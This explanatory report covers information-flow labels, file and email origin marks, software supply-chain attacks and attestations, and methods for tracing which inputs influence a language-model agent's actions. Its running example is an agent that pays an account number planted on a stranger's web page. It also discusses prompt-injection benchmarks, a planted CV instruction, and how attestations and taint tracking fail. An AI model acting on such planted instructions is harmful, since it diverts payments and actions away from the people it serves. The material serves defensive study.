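A tester can check the company's agent by changing one digit of the account number on the stranger's page and keeping everything else the same. If the payment goes to a different account, the agent has failed. Because the definition is based on a comparison between runs, a log of one payment can reveal a violation only if it shows what would have happened with other inputs.

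Practical systems enforce less than noninterference, partly because useful programs violate it on purpose. An employee might ask the agent to order fittings from the cheapest supplier it can find online. Prices on the web must affect that order, which noninterference forbids. The same problem arises with secrets. In one of Myers and Liskov's examples, researchers publish statistics that depend on patients' medical records. Such systems need exceptions and rules about who may make them.

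Programs also influence each other in ways that labels on data don't cover. Sabelfeld and Myers list running time, power use and whether a program ever finishes. An untrusted file that makes the payment program run forever affects a trusted result without altering any field. A designer therefore has to choose which effects to count. Myers and Liskov, for example, leave out timing.

Even full noninterference wouldn't make the company's data correct. Sabelfeld and Myers point out that a system can damage integrity without any outside influence, by computing something incorrectly. The bookkeeper's mistyped digit would pass the test above because it stays the same whatever the web page contains.

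### Label creep

Labels can also spread to data that the untrusted input never affected, which researchers call *label creep*. Suppose the company keeps 100 supplier records in ten files of ten, with one label for each file, and the stranger's page affects only Harlow's record. When the agent saves that record, all ten records in its file are labeled untrusted. A program that tidies phone numbers then reads four files, including that one, and writes all four back. If the system labels everything a program writes with the join of the labels on everything it has read, 40 records are now labeled untrusted. When the annual address check reads and rewrites all ten files, all 100 records are labeled untrusted, even though the page affected only one.

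In a 1977 MITRE report, Biba described a variant of the low-water mark policy that lowers the integrity level of data as well as programs. He warned that careless programs could lower everything to the lowest level in use. Sabelfeld and Myers conclude that label creep makes labelling at run time too restrictive for general use. A company that sees a warning on every supplier will probably start ignoring the warnings or clearing the labels in bulk.

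Enck and colleagues found that TaintDroid marked too much data as tainted when it tracked the IMSI, a number that identifies a phone's subscriber. The IMSI begins with codes for the country and the network, which Android also uses as settings when it sends other data. Because TaintDroid put one tag on each message between apps, everything sent with those codes became tainted, and the taint kept spreading. Enck and colleagues recommend tagging individual parts of a message in such cases. In a benchmark that only exchanged messages, this made Android 50% to 475% slower, compared with about 35% to 230% for one tag per message.

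Finer labels reduce label creep but add overhead. Ignoring implicit flows also reduces it, but lets untrusted data influence some results without marking them. Checking programs before they run avoids much of this trade-off, but requires the source code and someone willing to label it.

### Labels across programs

A tracker inside one program can't make the next program keep its marks. In the 2000s, researchers moved the tracking into the system that runs the programs. Asbestos and HiStar were new operating systems built this way, and Flume brought the idea to ordinary Linux programs. In all three, each process (a running program) has a label, and so do the files and messages it uses. When a process tries to read a file or receive a message, the system compares the labels. It either refuses or makes sure that the process carries the new restriction from then on, which also applies to everything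 the process writes. A badly written program in the middle can't drop the label, because the system holds it.

These designs work without any knowledge of how a program works, which is useful if the program is a language model. But Enck and colleagues note that they cannot follow data inside an untrusted application, so they can't show which inputs affected which outputs. After a process has read one untrusted file and nine trusted ones, everything it writes gets the same label, and the count from ten records to 100 begins again.

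Myers and Liskov worked on the separate question of who may remove a label. Military systems left this to a central authority. In Myers and Liskov's design, a label lists the data's owners and the readers each owner allows. When a program combines data, the result keeps every owner's restrictions, so only people whom all the owners allow may read it. Each owner can relax only its own restrictions. In the medical study, a statistics company analyses the researchers' patient data using its own private database. At first only the company may read the result, because its own rule allows nobody else. It then lifts that rule for the result alone, so the researchers can read the result while the database stays private. Most of the checking happens before the program runs.

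The Jif compiler implemented this kind of label checking. *SIF*, by Chong, Vikram and Myers, later introduced a framework for web applications that enforces confidentiality and integrity labels, partly at compile time and partly at run time.

Few companies adopted these techniques. In 2003, Sabelfeld and Myers wrote that research on protecting confidential information had relatively little effect on commercial systems. Enck and colleagues add that languages with built-in labels require careful programming and often don't fit existing software. Even Perl's much simpler taint mode slightly slows every Perl program, including those that don't use it, and since version 5.18 people building Perl can leave it out. Researchers still draw on the early work. Wang and colleagues started their 2026 survey of agent tracing from fifteen works, including Denning's paper and Sabelfeld and Myers's survey.

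Windows Vista brought one form of integrity label to ordinary computers. It ran Internet Explorer at a low integrity level, so that an attacker who took over the browser couldn't change system files. The rule, which is close to Biba's ring policy, stops the browser from writing to more trusted places, but a more trusted program can still open a file that the browser saved and act on its contents.

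## Signatures and origin marks in files, email and software packages

Windows marks downloaded files so that a more trusted program can check where a file came from before opening it. Email servers and software registries use marks for similar purposes. An intermediary can drop a mark, or pass it on intact to a receiver who thinks it proves more than it does.

### The Mark of the Web

The *Mark of the Web* is metadata that Windows keeps with a file from an untrusted source. As Stevens (2025), in *Mark of the Web*, explains, browsers write it when they save a download, and Outlook writes it when a user saves an attachment. On disks formatted with NTFS, the usual Windows file system, the mark sits in a separate stream called Zone.Identifier, which belongs to the file but isn't part of its contents. A typical mark looks like this:

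```
[ZoneTransfer]
ZoneId=3
HostUrl=(the address of the download)
```

Zone 3 is the internet. The zone is an integrity label, and the address is a small piece of provenance.

Other programs read the mark when somebody opens the file. SmartScreen, a Windows safety feature, warns the user before a marked program runs, and Word opens a marked document in a restricted mode called Protected View. Office also blocks macros, which are small programs inside documents, if the file came from the internet, according to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*.

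The mark isn't signed, so anyone who can edit the file can change or remove it. Users can also clear it by ticking "Unblock" in the file's properties. The bigger weakness is that Windows treats a file with no mark much like a file made on the same computer, so the protection depends on every program that saves, copies or unpacks a file to add or keep the mark. The version of the curl download tool that comes with Windows 11 doesn't add it. A USB stick formatted with FAT32 can't store the mark, so a file copied there loses it.

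Archives cause the same problem. When a browser downloads a zip file, it marks the zip file, but the documents inside are still only data in the archive. Extracting them creates new files, and the archive program has to copy the mark to each one. The free archive program 7-Zip began to support the mark in June 2022, according to SecurityWeek. But if a user opened an archive in 7-Zip's file manager, opened a second archive inside it and extracted a file from there, the file got no mark. Openwall (2025) quotes 7-Zip's change note, which describes this flaw, CVE-2025-0411, as a failure to pass on the Zone.Identifier stream from nested archives.

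Criminals found the flaw before researchers did. Trend Micro's *CVE-2025-0411* describes a campaign, discovered by its researchers in September 2024, that sent Ukrainian organisations double archives containing SmokeLoader, a program that installs other malware. The attackers also disguised files with look-alike letters from another alphabet. 7-Zip fixed the flaw in version 24.09, on 30 November 2024, nearly two and a half years after it first supported the mark.

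In taint-tracking terms, 7-Zip failed to pass the taint on to the files it extracted, even though nobody had decided that those files were safe. If Windows had marked trusted files and distrusted the rest, the same bug would have caused only needless warnings, and somebody would have reported it.

### Email forwarding

SecurityWeek reports that the attackers in Ukraine sent their archives from real email accounts they had taken over. Email authentication can't detect this because it identifies the domain (the part of an address after the @) responsible for a message, but not the person who wrote it.

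There are two main checks:

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework). The owner of a domain publishes a list of servers that may send its mail. The receiving server takes the domain from the message's return address and checks whether the server now connecting to it is on that domain's list.
- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail). The sending server signs the body and some of the header lines with a private key, and the domain's owner publishes the matching public key. A valid signature proves that somebody with the domain's key signed that text and that nobody has changed it since.

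An email can pass both SPF and DKIM even if neither verified domain matches the one in the "From" line that the reader sees. A third standard, DMARC, requires at least one of them to match.

Forwarding interferes with both SPF and DKIM. Suppose Harlow emails an invoice to an employee's old university address, and the university forwards it to the company. SPF fails because the company receives the message from the university's server, which isn't on Harlow's list. If the university puts in its own return address, SPF passes, but for the university's domain. The DKIM signature survives as long as nobody changes the message, but a mailing list that adds a footer breaks it. Genuine mail fails these checks quite often, so receivers make exceptions for forwarded mail.

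Forwarding can also make a forged message pass SPF. *Forward Pass* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2023) studied 16 email providers and four mailing-list services. In one attack, the attacker sent a message with a forged state.gov sender address to their own Outlook account, which forwarded it to the victim. The US State Department used Microsoft's email service, so its SPF list included Microsoft's servers. The forwarded message came from one of those servers and therefore passed. SPF assumes that only the domain's owner can send mail through the listed servers, but Microsoft's servers carry mail for many customers. With this and related attacks, the researchers could forge mail from tens of thousands of popular domains. They reported the flaws to the providers.

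This is a nearly pure case of trust laundering, because the forged address had no authority when it reached Microsoft but had the State Department's authority when it left.

The *Authenticated Received Chain*, or ARC, is meant to fix the authentication failures that forwarding causes. Each participating forwarder adds three header lines. The first records the SPF, DKIM and DMARC results from when the message arrived. The second is a signature over the message as the forwarder sends it on. The third is a signature over the ARC lines so far, which links each forwarder's record to the earlier ones. In the Harlow example, SPF would fail at the company's server, but the server could read in the university's signed record that SPF had passed when the invoice arrived there.

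ARC preserves provenance that forwarding would otherwise destroy. Its signatures prove that the university made the record, but not that the record is true, since anyone can run a mail server and sign a false one. A receiver who relies on ARC therefore has to decide which forwarders to believe about the checks they made and any changes to the text.

A DKIM signature can mislead even when every server behaves correctly. In April 2025 the software developer Nick Johnson described receiving a phishing email with a valid Google signature. The attacker had written the phishing text into a field that Google copies into its automatic security alerts, received an alert containing that text, which Google had signed, and passed it on to Johnson with the signature intact.

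### Thompson's compiler

Software passes through many more programs than an email does before anyone uses it. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed that one of those programs can add a backdoor that appears in nobody's source code. The argument runs as follows:

1. An attacker changes a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. Anybody who reads the compiler's source code can see this change.
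2. The attacker adds a second change, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles its own source code.
3. The attacker compiles this version once and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both changes from the source code.

The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean. But the only way to build a new compiler is with the installed one, which puts both changes back. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

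A complete record of provenance wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because it would accurately list the right source code and the official compiler. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler later developed a practical test that uses a second, unrelated compiler. The tester compiles the official compiler's source code with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the official compiler has no backdoor and compilation always gives the same output for the same input, the final program should match the official one bit for bit. To pass the test, an attacker would also have to plant a suitable backdoor in the second compiler.

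### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

The attack on SolarWinds, a company that makes network management software, altered the software while it was being built, as Thompson's did, but by a simpler method. Intruders put a hidden program on the server where SolarWinds built its Orion product. When a build began, the program swapped one source file for an altered copy, and when the build finished, it put the original back. SolarWinds then signed the update with its own key and sent it out in the spring of 2020, and about 18,000 customers received it. The intruders then broke into a small share of them, which the White House later put at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

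The valid signature proved that SolarWinds had released the file and that nobody had changed it afterwards, and customers took it to mean that SolarWinds had written the code. The developers had reviewed the code in their repository, but nobody had reviewed the file that the server compiled.

The XZ Utils backdoor came from one of the project's own maintainers. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include, and a single volunteer had maintained it for years. In late 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful patches. Other accounts, probably belonging to the same people, pressed the volunteer to share the work. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor. On some Linux systems, the remote login program loads the XZ library, and there the backdoor would have let the holder of a certain key run any command.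 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that logins were taking about half a second too long. It had reached test versions of several Linux distributions but hardly any stable ones.

At SolarWinds, malicious code came to be trusted because it passed through a trusted build server, though nobody entitled to approve it had done so. The XZ Utils release was approved by Jia Tan, a dishonest maintainer who was entitled to approve releases, so this report classes that step as an endorsement rather than laundering. A better record of what the build server did could help in a case like SolarWinds, but a project in the position of XZ Utils needs somebody else to check the maintainer.

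Part of the XZ backdoor depended on a gap in provenance. Its main code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files, but the script that unpacked it during a build was only in the release archive, which Jia Tan had prepared and uploaded. Distributions that built from the archive assumed that it matched the public source code.

### A shared build step

Attackers have increasingly targeted open-source packages. Google has tracked the growth for several years and cites a series of large campaigns in 2025 and the first half of 2026.

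In March 2025, an attacker compromised tj-actions/changed-files, a tool that lists the files a code change affects. The tool runs on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for building and testing software automatically, and more than 23,000 projects used it. Most referred to it by a version tag, such as "v45". A tag is a name that points to a particular version of the code, and whoever controls the tool can point it to a different version. The attacker used a stolen access token to point nearly all the tags to malicious code, so projects ran that code without having changed anything themselves.

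The code read passwords and keys from the memory of the machine running the build and printed them in the build log, which anyone could read if the project was public. The security company Endor Labs later counted 218 projects that had leaked secrets this way, far fewer than the number of projects exposed to the attack. Projects could protect themselves by referring to the tool by its hash, a fingerprint computed from the code, because changed code has a different hash.

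### Build attestations

A *build attestation* is a signed statement about how a particular file was made. In simplified form, it contains:

```
file:      example-1.4.0.tgz, and its hash
source:    example/project, branch main
workflow:  release.yml
builder:   a runner hosted by GitHub
```

Most of the rules come from two projects. in-toto defines a common format for such statements. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what a statement about a build should contain and how hard it should be to forge. Under SLSA's *Tracks*, a build's provenance covers who built the file, by what process and from what inputs.

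On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, a release with an attestation works roughly like this:

1. A maintainer accepts a change, which starts the project's release workflow on a runner at GitHub.
2. GitHub makes a short-lived identity token available to the workflow. The token identifies the repository, workflow and branch.
3. The workflow builds the package and computes its hash.
4. The workflow presents the token to Fulcio, a service of the Sigstore project, which returns a short-lived certificate for that identity.
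5. The workflow signs the attestation and uploads it with the package. npm accepts an identity token instead of a password, an arrangement called trusted publishing.
6. Anyone installing the package can check the signature, compare the hash and decide whether this repository and builder are the ones they expected.

SLSA's *Build* sets out levels for how much the attestation is worth:

| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
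|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | Provenance showing how the package was built | Mistakes |
| L2 | A hosted build platform that generates signed provenance | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build |

in-toto can also cover the steps before and after the build. A project's owner signs a plan that lists each step and who may carry it out. Whoever carries out a step signs a record of the files that went in and came out, and a verifier checks that the records fit together and follow the plan. On SLSA's blog, in-toto's maintainers stress that the framework includes this kind of verification as well as the format, which some of its users hadn't realised.

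### The TanStack attack

TanStack makes popular JavaScript libraries for web applications. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes, according to OSV's security advisory *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026). Installing one ran a program that stole cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and SSH keys. If the victim maintained npm packages, the program added itself to those too. It spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath.

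The attacker never stole an npm password and never had permission to edit TanStack's repository. TanStack's own account, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces, traces the attack through four steps:

1. The attacker made a copy of the repository and proposed a change to the original. One of TanStack's workflows automatically ran the proposed code to measure its effect on the size of the package.
2. The code altered TanStack's build cache, a store of downloaded packages that speeds up later builds. The attacker then withdrew the proposal, but the cache kept the altered files.
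3. Nearly eight hours later a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix. The release workflow loaded the cache and ran the attacker's files.
4. Those files took the identity token from the runner's memory and used it to publish packages directly to npm. The attacker had copied the script for this from the tj-actions attack.

Whoever wrote the measuring workflow saw part of the danger and gave the job read-only permissions. But those permissions didn't cover the cache, which GitHub shared between the measuring and release workflows. Biba's strict policy would have stopped the release workflow from reading a cache that a stranger's code could write to.

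The malicious packages had valid attestations, which named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and its main branch. As SLSA (2026) explains, these details were accurate because the attacker's code ran inside that workflow. A user who checked for the expected builder and repository would still have accepted the packages.

npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, according to the SLSA project, though news reports described the attestations as Level 3. At Level 3, one build must not be able to alter a cache that another build uses or affect a later build's environment, and no build may access the platform's secrets, such as its signing key. The TanStack attack violated all these conditions. A platform that met them would have blocked the altered cache, but it would not have fixed the workflow that ran a stranger's code, a flaw SLSA doesn't cover.

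The attacker's files broke TanStack's tests, so the release workflow visibly failed and skipped its publishing step, yet the packages still appeared on npm. Standard tools for verifying attestations don't check whether the workflow succeeded, though SLSA notes that an alert for packages published from a failed workflow would have caught the attack within minutes. An outside researcher reported the packages after about 20 minutes. TanStack considers the broken tests lucky, since a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the victims, but the investigators it hired found no sign that the attackers had altered the code it delivers to users.

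The attacker also exploited two weaker marks of origin. According to OSV, each malicious package loaded extra code from an address that named TanStack's repository. The code was in the attacker's copy of the repository, but GitHub serves code from every copy under the original's name. The attacker's first malicious commit listed "claude" as its author. TanStack points out that this identity was invented and unrelated to Anthropic's model.

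Similar cases followed. In June, attackers took over the build process behind 32 of Red Hat's npm packages and produced valid attestations, according to *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised, 57 More Follow* (Tech Times, 2026). In August, *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Socket, 2026) reported ten malicious versions of one package, all with valid provenance. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another such package in September.

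### What a valid attestation establishes

A valid attestation shows that a file with a given hash was built by a particular workflow, on a particular platform, from a particular repository. This holds only if the platform is sound. The attestation doesn't show that the source code is harmless, that the workflow was safe, or that the workflow ran the code the maintainers intended. The hash covers everything in the package, including any documentation that a coding agent might read as instructions, but a matching hash shows only that nobody changed the documentation after the build.

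An attestation would have done little against the SolarWinds intruders. They controlled the build server, so its attestation would probably have listed the correct repository and omitted the swapped file. For this case, SLSA claims only that its higher levels make a build platform harder to compromise by requiring stronger controls. Level 3 protects builds from each other, but the platform itself still needs protection.

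Attestations would have helped a little more with XZ Utils. If distributions had accepted only archives built from the public repository by a hosted platform, Jia Tan would have had to put the script in the repository, where other people could see it, instead of adding it to the archive by hand. But Jia Tan could add files to the repository, and had already put the main part of the backdoor there without anyone noticing.

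The harm in the tj-actions case was leaked secrets, so a project's finished package could be clean and its attestation accurate even though its passwords were visible in the build log. An attestation that listed every tool used in the build could have helped investigators find the affected projects afterwards.

SLSA's more recent *Source Track* covers how code gets into a repository, including whether somebody reviewed a change and which identities took part. Users can then refuse packages whose source code nobody reviewed. This would have hindered Jia Tan, provided the reviewer was a different person and not another invented one. Review can also fail in ways that a record like this would not reveal. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes an October 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a library for connecting programs to language models, in which the attackers used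 stolen GitHub tokens both to submit malicious packages and to approve them.

### The case for a narrow guarantee

Supporters of attestations reply that a guarantee can be narrow and still remove whole classes of attack. One class is dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes an impostor package and gets a company's software to install it. The attacker can't produce an attestation from the real project's repository, so SLSA considers Level 2 an effective protection. In another attack, on the server administration tool Webmin, the attacker made the build system use source files that didn't match the public repository. SLSA argues that a compliant build server would have recorded the files it used, so users could have spotted the difference.

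Stolen passwords are a third class. In September 2025 a phishing email tricked the maintainer of chalk, debug and other npm packages into giving up access to the account. The attacker published malicious versions of 18 packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. An attacker with only a stolen npm login can't make GitHub run the project's release workflow, and so can't produce the attestation that comes from it. If the packages had always come with attestations and users' software had required them, the software would have rejected these versions. Without that requirement, it would have accepted them even though they had no attestations.

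The reply is convincing for those classes, and the TanStack attack doesn't refute it. The attacker had to chain three weaknesses, which is harder than stealing a password. But each improvement also moves trust to somebody else. On GitHub, a project currently reaches Level 3 by using a shared workflow that its developers can't edit, so its users have to trust whoever controls that workflow. Few organisations can check every attestation for every package they use, so SLSA also lets a trusted verifier check them and publish one signed summary. Anyone who relies on the summary has to trust the verifier, just as anyone who relies on an ARC record has to trust the forwarder that signed it.

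Independent groups can reduce reliance on any one party by building the same source code on their own machines and comparing the results, much as in Wheeler's test. This requires builds that give identical output every time, which many projects don't yet have. Where this works, a rebuild from the public repository would expose a swapped file like the one at SolarWinds, and an altered cache like the one at TanStack wouldn't affect the rebuild. With XZ Utils, the result would have depended on the source used, because a rebuild from Jia Tan's release archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly.

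## How a language model breaks the link between input and output

Rebuilding a package can expose an altered build because a compiler follows written rules to turn source code into a finished program. No such rules connect each part of a language model's output to a part of its input. When the agent wrote its note about Harlow, the model received the stranger's page, the employee's request and the developer's instructions together, and returned a few unlabeled sentences. To label the note correctly, somebody has to work out which inputs those sentences depend on.

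### Why taint tracking stops at a model call

TaintDroid can put a tag beside every variable because each instruction in an app names the variables it uses. A program that calls a language model joins all the inputs into one sequence of tokens. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these through its layers to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Every earlier token takes part in computing the next one. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *GIF* that any token may weakly affect any later one, so a tracker that aims for noninterference either marks almost everything or needs an impractical amount of computation.

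Reading the model's code doesn't help to trace an output back to its input. In an ordinary program, an "if" statement shows that the choice between "cheque" and "transfer" depends on the web page, and a checker can examine both branches. A model runs the same kind of arithmetic whatever the question, and its choice between the two words depends on a huge number of values set during training.

An investigator could ignore the model and compare the note with the page. This works for Harlow's account number, because the digits match, but it fails when the model paraphrases. For example, a statement on the page that Harlow no longer accepts cheques could become an instruction in the note to pay by transfer only, with no phrase in common. Even a match may not show that the page was the source, because the model might also have received a signed contract containing the same digits.

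According to *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), program analyses have mostly handled this broken link in one of two ways. Some treat the model's output as unconnected to its input, which drops every label at every call and so launders any untrusted data that passes through. Others give the output the labels of all the inputs.

### Content, decisions and later sessions

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, divide the flows through an agent into three classes:

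- *Explicit content propagation*: something from the source appears in the agent's action, possibly reworded. The agent reads that a museum "shuts at five" and emails a colleague that it closes at 17:00.
- *Implicit control influence*: the source changes what the agent does without appearing in the action. The agent reads a forecast of rain and books an indoor table, and the booking doesn't mention the weather.
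- *Asynchronous provenance reuse*: the agent stores something in one session and uses it in another. It saves a colleague's train time on Monday and orders a taxi for that time on Thursday.

Asynchronous reuse overlaps with the other two classes, because a stored item must still appear in the later action or influence it. For example, the Harlow payment was explicit content propagation across two sessions.

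Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint, a program that searches an agent's log for these flows after the agent has finished. When the agent stores data in memory, NeuroTaint saves the data's labels with it, and restores them when the agent fetches the data. For each sink, it compares the values in the tool call with every source that could have reached that sink. It looks first for a unique marker that it added to the source earlier, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning. If it finds none of these, it gives a second language model the agent's history with the source replaced by neutral text, and that model predicts whether the agent would still have made the call. NeuroTaint doesn't rerun the agent to check the prediction.

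To test NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues wrote TaintBench, 400 scenarios across 20 software frameworks for building agents. The source influences the sink in half of the scenarios. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.928. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of flows found, and a perfect score is 1. A baseline modelled on FIDES, which enforces integrity labels on agents, scored 0.522.

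The comparison favours NeuroTaint. Its developers built the benchmark around the three classes it was designed to detect. The baseline decides whether to allow a call before it happens, and a path from an untrusted source to a sink can be reason enough to block it. TaintBench counts 106 such decisions as false alarms. NeuroTaint works on finished logs, so it would have found the Harlow payment only after the money had gone. The baseline also flagged nothing on four of the frameworks, which looks more like a problem with the set-up than a weakness of labels. Leaving those four out would raise the baseline's score to about 0.58.

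NeuroTaint's low number of false alarms also calls for caution. Cai and colleagues normally required a similarity of 0.60 to raise an alarm, but 0.95 under their "safe-control" policies. If those policies applied to the scenarios without a flow, as the name suggests, the higher threshold itself prevented some false alarms. Even so, NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the source and the action merely concerned the same topic. A purchasing agent would constantly face such false alarms, because most of its documents concern the same few suppliers.

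### Joining all the labels

The simplest way to label a model's output is to apply Denning's join to the labels of everything in the context. This can't miss a flow if the input labels are correct, but it causes label creep.

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks for the population of New York City. A search returns a trusted result of about 8.4 million and an untrusted one of around 8 million. The agent answers 8.4 million, which it could have done from the trusted result alone, but the join of the two labels marks the answer as untrusted.

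For a single call, it is usually right to give the output the join (the combined label) of all its inputs. Xu and colleagues studied model calls in open-source programs, where the program fills *placeholders* in a prompt with a user's question, a document or some other value. Only 12% to 14% of the placeholders had no visible effect on the output. Errors matter more in an agent, because each output goes back into the context and its label carries over to the next output.

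### Leaving inputs out

Siddiqui and colleagues try to find a better label by running the model on fewer inputs:

1. The model answers using all the documents.
2. The system removes the less trusted documents and computes how likely the model would now be to give the same answer.
3. If the answer is still nearly as likely, the system leaves those documents out.
4. The model writes a new answer from the remaining documents, and the system returns that answer with their label.

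Step 2 is an estimate, and an attacker could write a document that distorts it. But the model never sees the removed documents when it writes the final answer, so none of their content can enter it. A bad estimate may make the answer worse, but it can't give untrusted text a trusted label. An attacker can still add distracting material that keeps the system from finding a better label.

The method found the better label in 17 of 20 agent conversations where one was possible with the smaller of two Llama-2 models, and in 19 with the larger. On questions about news articles, it succeeded 57% of the time with the smaller model and 39% with the larger. The models are old and the agent test was small, but the guarantee doesn't depend on either. The number of extra model calls grows with the number of labels and, in the worst case, exponentially with the number of documents.

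*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same safeguard before an agent acts. A *dependency screener* picks out the parts of the agent's history that matter for its next step. The system joins the labels of those parts and hides anything with a label more restrictive than the joined label before the model chooses a tool call. If the joined label doesn't meet the tool's requirements, the user has to confirm the call.

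The screener can be a second language model or a small neural network trained on attention scores, which measure how strongly each part of the history affected the output. The network was right only 81% of the time on test data. Because the system hides what the screener leaves out, a mistake causes a needless confirmation or leaves the agent without a fact it needed. If the system instead used the network to label outputs directly, many labels would be wrong.

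In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks against agents, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. However, it didn't track one possible injection because the text containing it was labelled as the user's own. Without attacks, the agent completed about 7% to 10% fewer tasks than an undefended one. The loss was larger in tasks using the messaging service Slack, where the success rate fell to 33% with the neural network and 22% with the second model. Many of those tasks require the agent to act on web pages, and the tests skipped any call that would have needed a user's confirmation. RTBAS also roughly doubled the running time.

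Leaving inputs out doesn't help when the agent needs an untrusted input. If the system hid the note about Harlow, the agent would not know which account to pay.

Some methods remove inputs only to measure their influence, then label the original output. These methods can miss the influence of duplicated information. If two web pages list the stranger's account number, removing either one leaves the agent's output unchanged, so each looks irrelevant. Removing both would show that the number came from them.

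### Gradients and second opinions

Štorek and colleagues measure influence without removing anything. They calculate how far the probabilities of the next token would move if somebody slightly changed the embeddings of one piece of the input. Their measure is:

influence = ½ Σ log(1 + *τλᵢ*)

Here *τ* sets the size of the change, and each *λᵢ* is the strength of the model's response to a change in one direction. In the paper's example, a CV contains a planted instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. The instruction has an influence of 82 bits on the recommendation, compared with 27 bits for the employer's criteria.

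They prove that the measure does not understate influence as changes to the input become very small, but an attacker can replace a whole sentence. The difference between small and large changes matters most when the model is confident. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a model that chooses between two tokens and scores the first 20*u* higher than the second, where the input sets *u*. At *u* = 1, the model is almost certain to choose the first token, and the gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny change in *u*, is about 0.00000004. This makes the input look irrelevant, yet at *u* = −1 the model would choose the other token. An agent copying an account number is likely to be just as confident about each digit.

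Asking a model which inputs mattered avoids this problem but introduces others. When Siddiqui and colleagues asked the larger Llama-2 model which documents it had used, it identified exactly the right set in 13% of cases on their hardest test, compared with 86% for their removal method. Xu and colleagues asked the small model Qwen3-8B whether each placeholder had influenced the output, and it answered yes almost 99% of the time. Three much stronger models did well enough that the researchers used their majority verdict as the reference for the whole study. But each model used about 10,000 tokens and took 13 seconds per placeholder, and judging an attacker's text exposes a model to any instructions hidden in it.

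Xu and colleagues compared several of these methods on four open models. A *spurious flow* is a label from an input that did not influence the output. The first two columns below show how well each method ranks real flows above spurious ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The last column shows the share of spurious flows each method removes when set to miss about 1% of real ones.

| Method | Duplicated content | Most confident outputs | Spurious flows removed |
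|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one input | 54.0–68.8 | 84.2–88.9 | 13.2–18.9% |
| Gradients, as in GIF | 62.6–73.7 | 62.5–75.3 | 0.6–12.1% |
| Attention with gradients, as in RTBAS | 84.2–98.7 | 82.8–88.5 | 14.7–29.4% |
| Sightline | 99.0–100.0 | 90.9–96.0 | 43.9–65.6% |

The researchers wrote their own versions of the competing methods. Štorek and colleagues report near-perfect recall for GIF on other benchmarks, where the task was to find planted instructions and leaked private data. That is a narrower task than finding every input a program's output depends on.

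### How Sightline works

Sightline uses attention, the part of a model that moves information between tokens. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the other steps process each token's position separately. An attention head gives each position up to the current one a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and combines information from those positions in proportion to the weights. For a small change at position *s*, Xu and colleagues prove this limit on the effect at a later position *t*:

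effect at *t* ≤ *a* × *c* × change at *s*

The attention weight from *t* to *s* is *a*, and *c* depends on the head and the text. If *a* is zero, the effect is zero. Applying the limit layer by layer shows that an input can have a first-order influence on the output, meaning an influence through very small changes, only if a chain of attention connects the two. The proof was checked by computer, but it doesn't fully cover hybrid models, which also move information between positions by means other than attention.

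The theorem alone rules out very little, because a model gives every placeholder at least some attention. Ignoring faint connections wouldn't be safe, because a piece of text helps determine how much attention it gets. In another of their examples, an input with *u* = −1 gets a weight of about two billionths. If *u* were 1, the input would get nearly all the attention and the output would change. The low weight depends on what the input contains, much as a skipped branch in Fenton's program depends on the value the program tests. None of the real flows measured in Qwen3-8B was close to this faint.

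An attention head can attend strongly to an input without influencing the output, since it may pass on nothing useful or another head may cancel its effect. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate that the model used an input. For every head, it records the average and highest attention from the output to a placeholder, and the placeholder's share of the attention to the whole prompt. A simple statistical model turns these figures into a score.

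The remaining question is how low a score must be before Sightline drops a label. With a target miss rate of 1% and 1,000 groups of related software projects, the calibration works like this:

1. Pick one real flow at random from each group and record its score.
2. Sort the 1,000 scores and use the tenth lowest as the threshold.
3. In new calls, keep the label of any placeholder that scores at or above the threshold and drop the rest.

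If a flow is drawn in the same way from a new group that resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 scores. The chance that it falls below the threshold is therefore at most 10 in 1,001, or just under 1%. This limit holds even if the scoring is poor, but then the threshold has to be so low that Sightline drops hardly any labels.

At 1%, Sightline removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the spurious flows, depending on the model. The lowest figure was for a hybrid model with attention in only 4 of its 42 layers. Most placeholders do influence the output, so Sightline correctly dropped roughly five to nine labels per hundred placeholders and wrongly dropped about one. The best competing method on each model removed 22.4% to 37.7% of the spurious flows. Programmers' real data wasn't available, so a language model filled the placeholders with plausible values based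 on the surrounding code.

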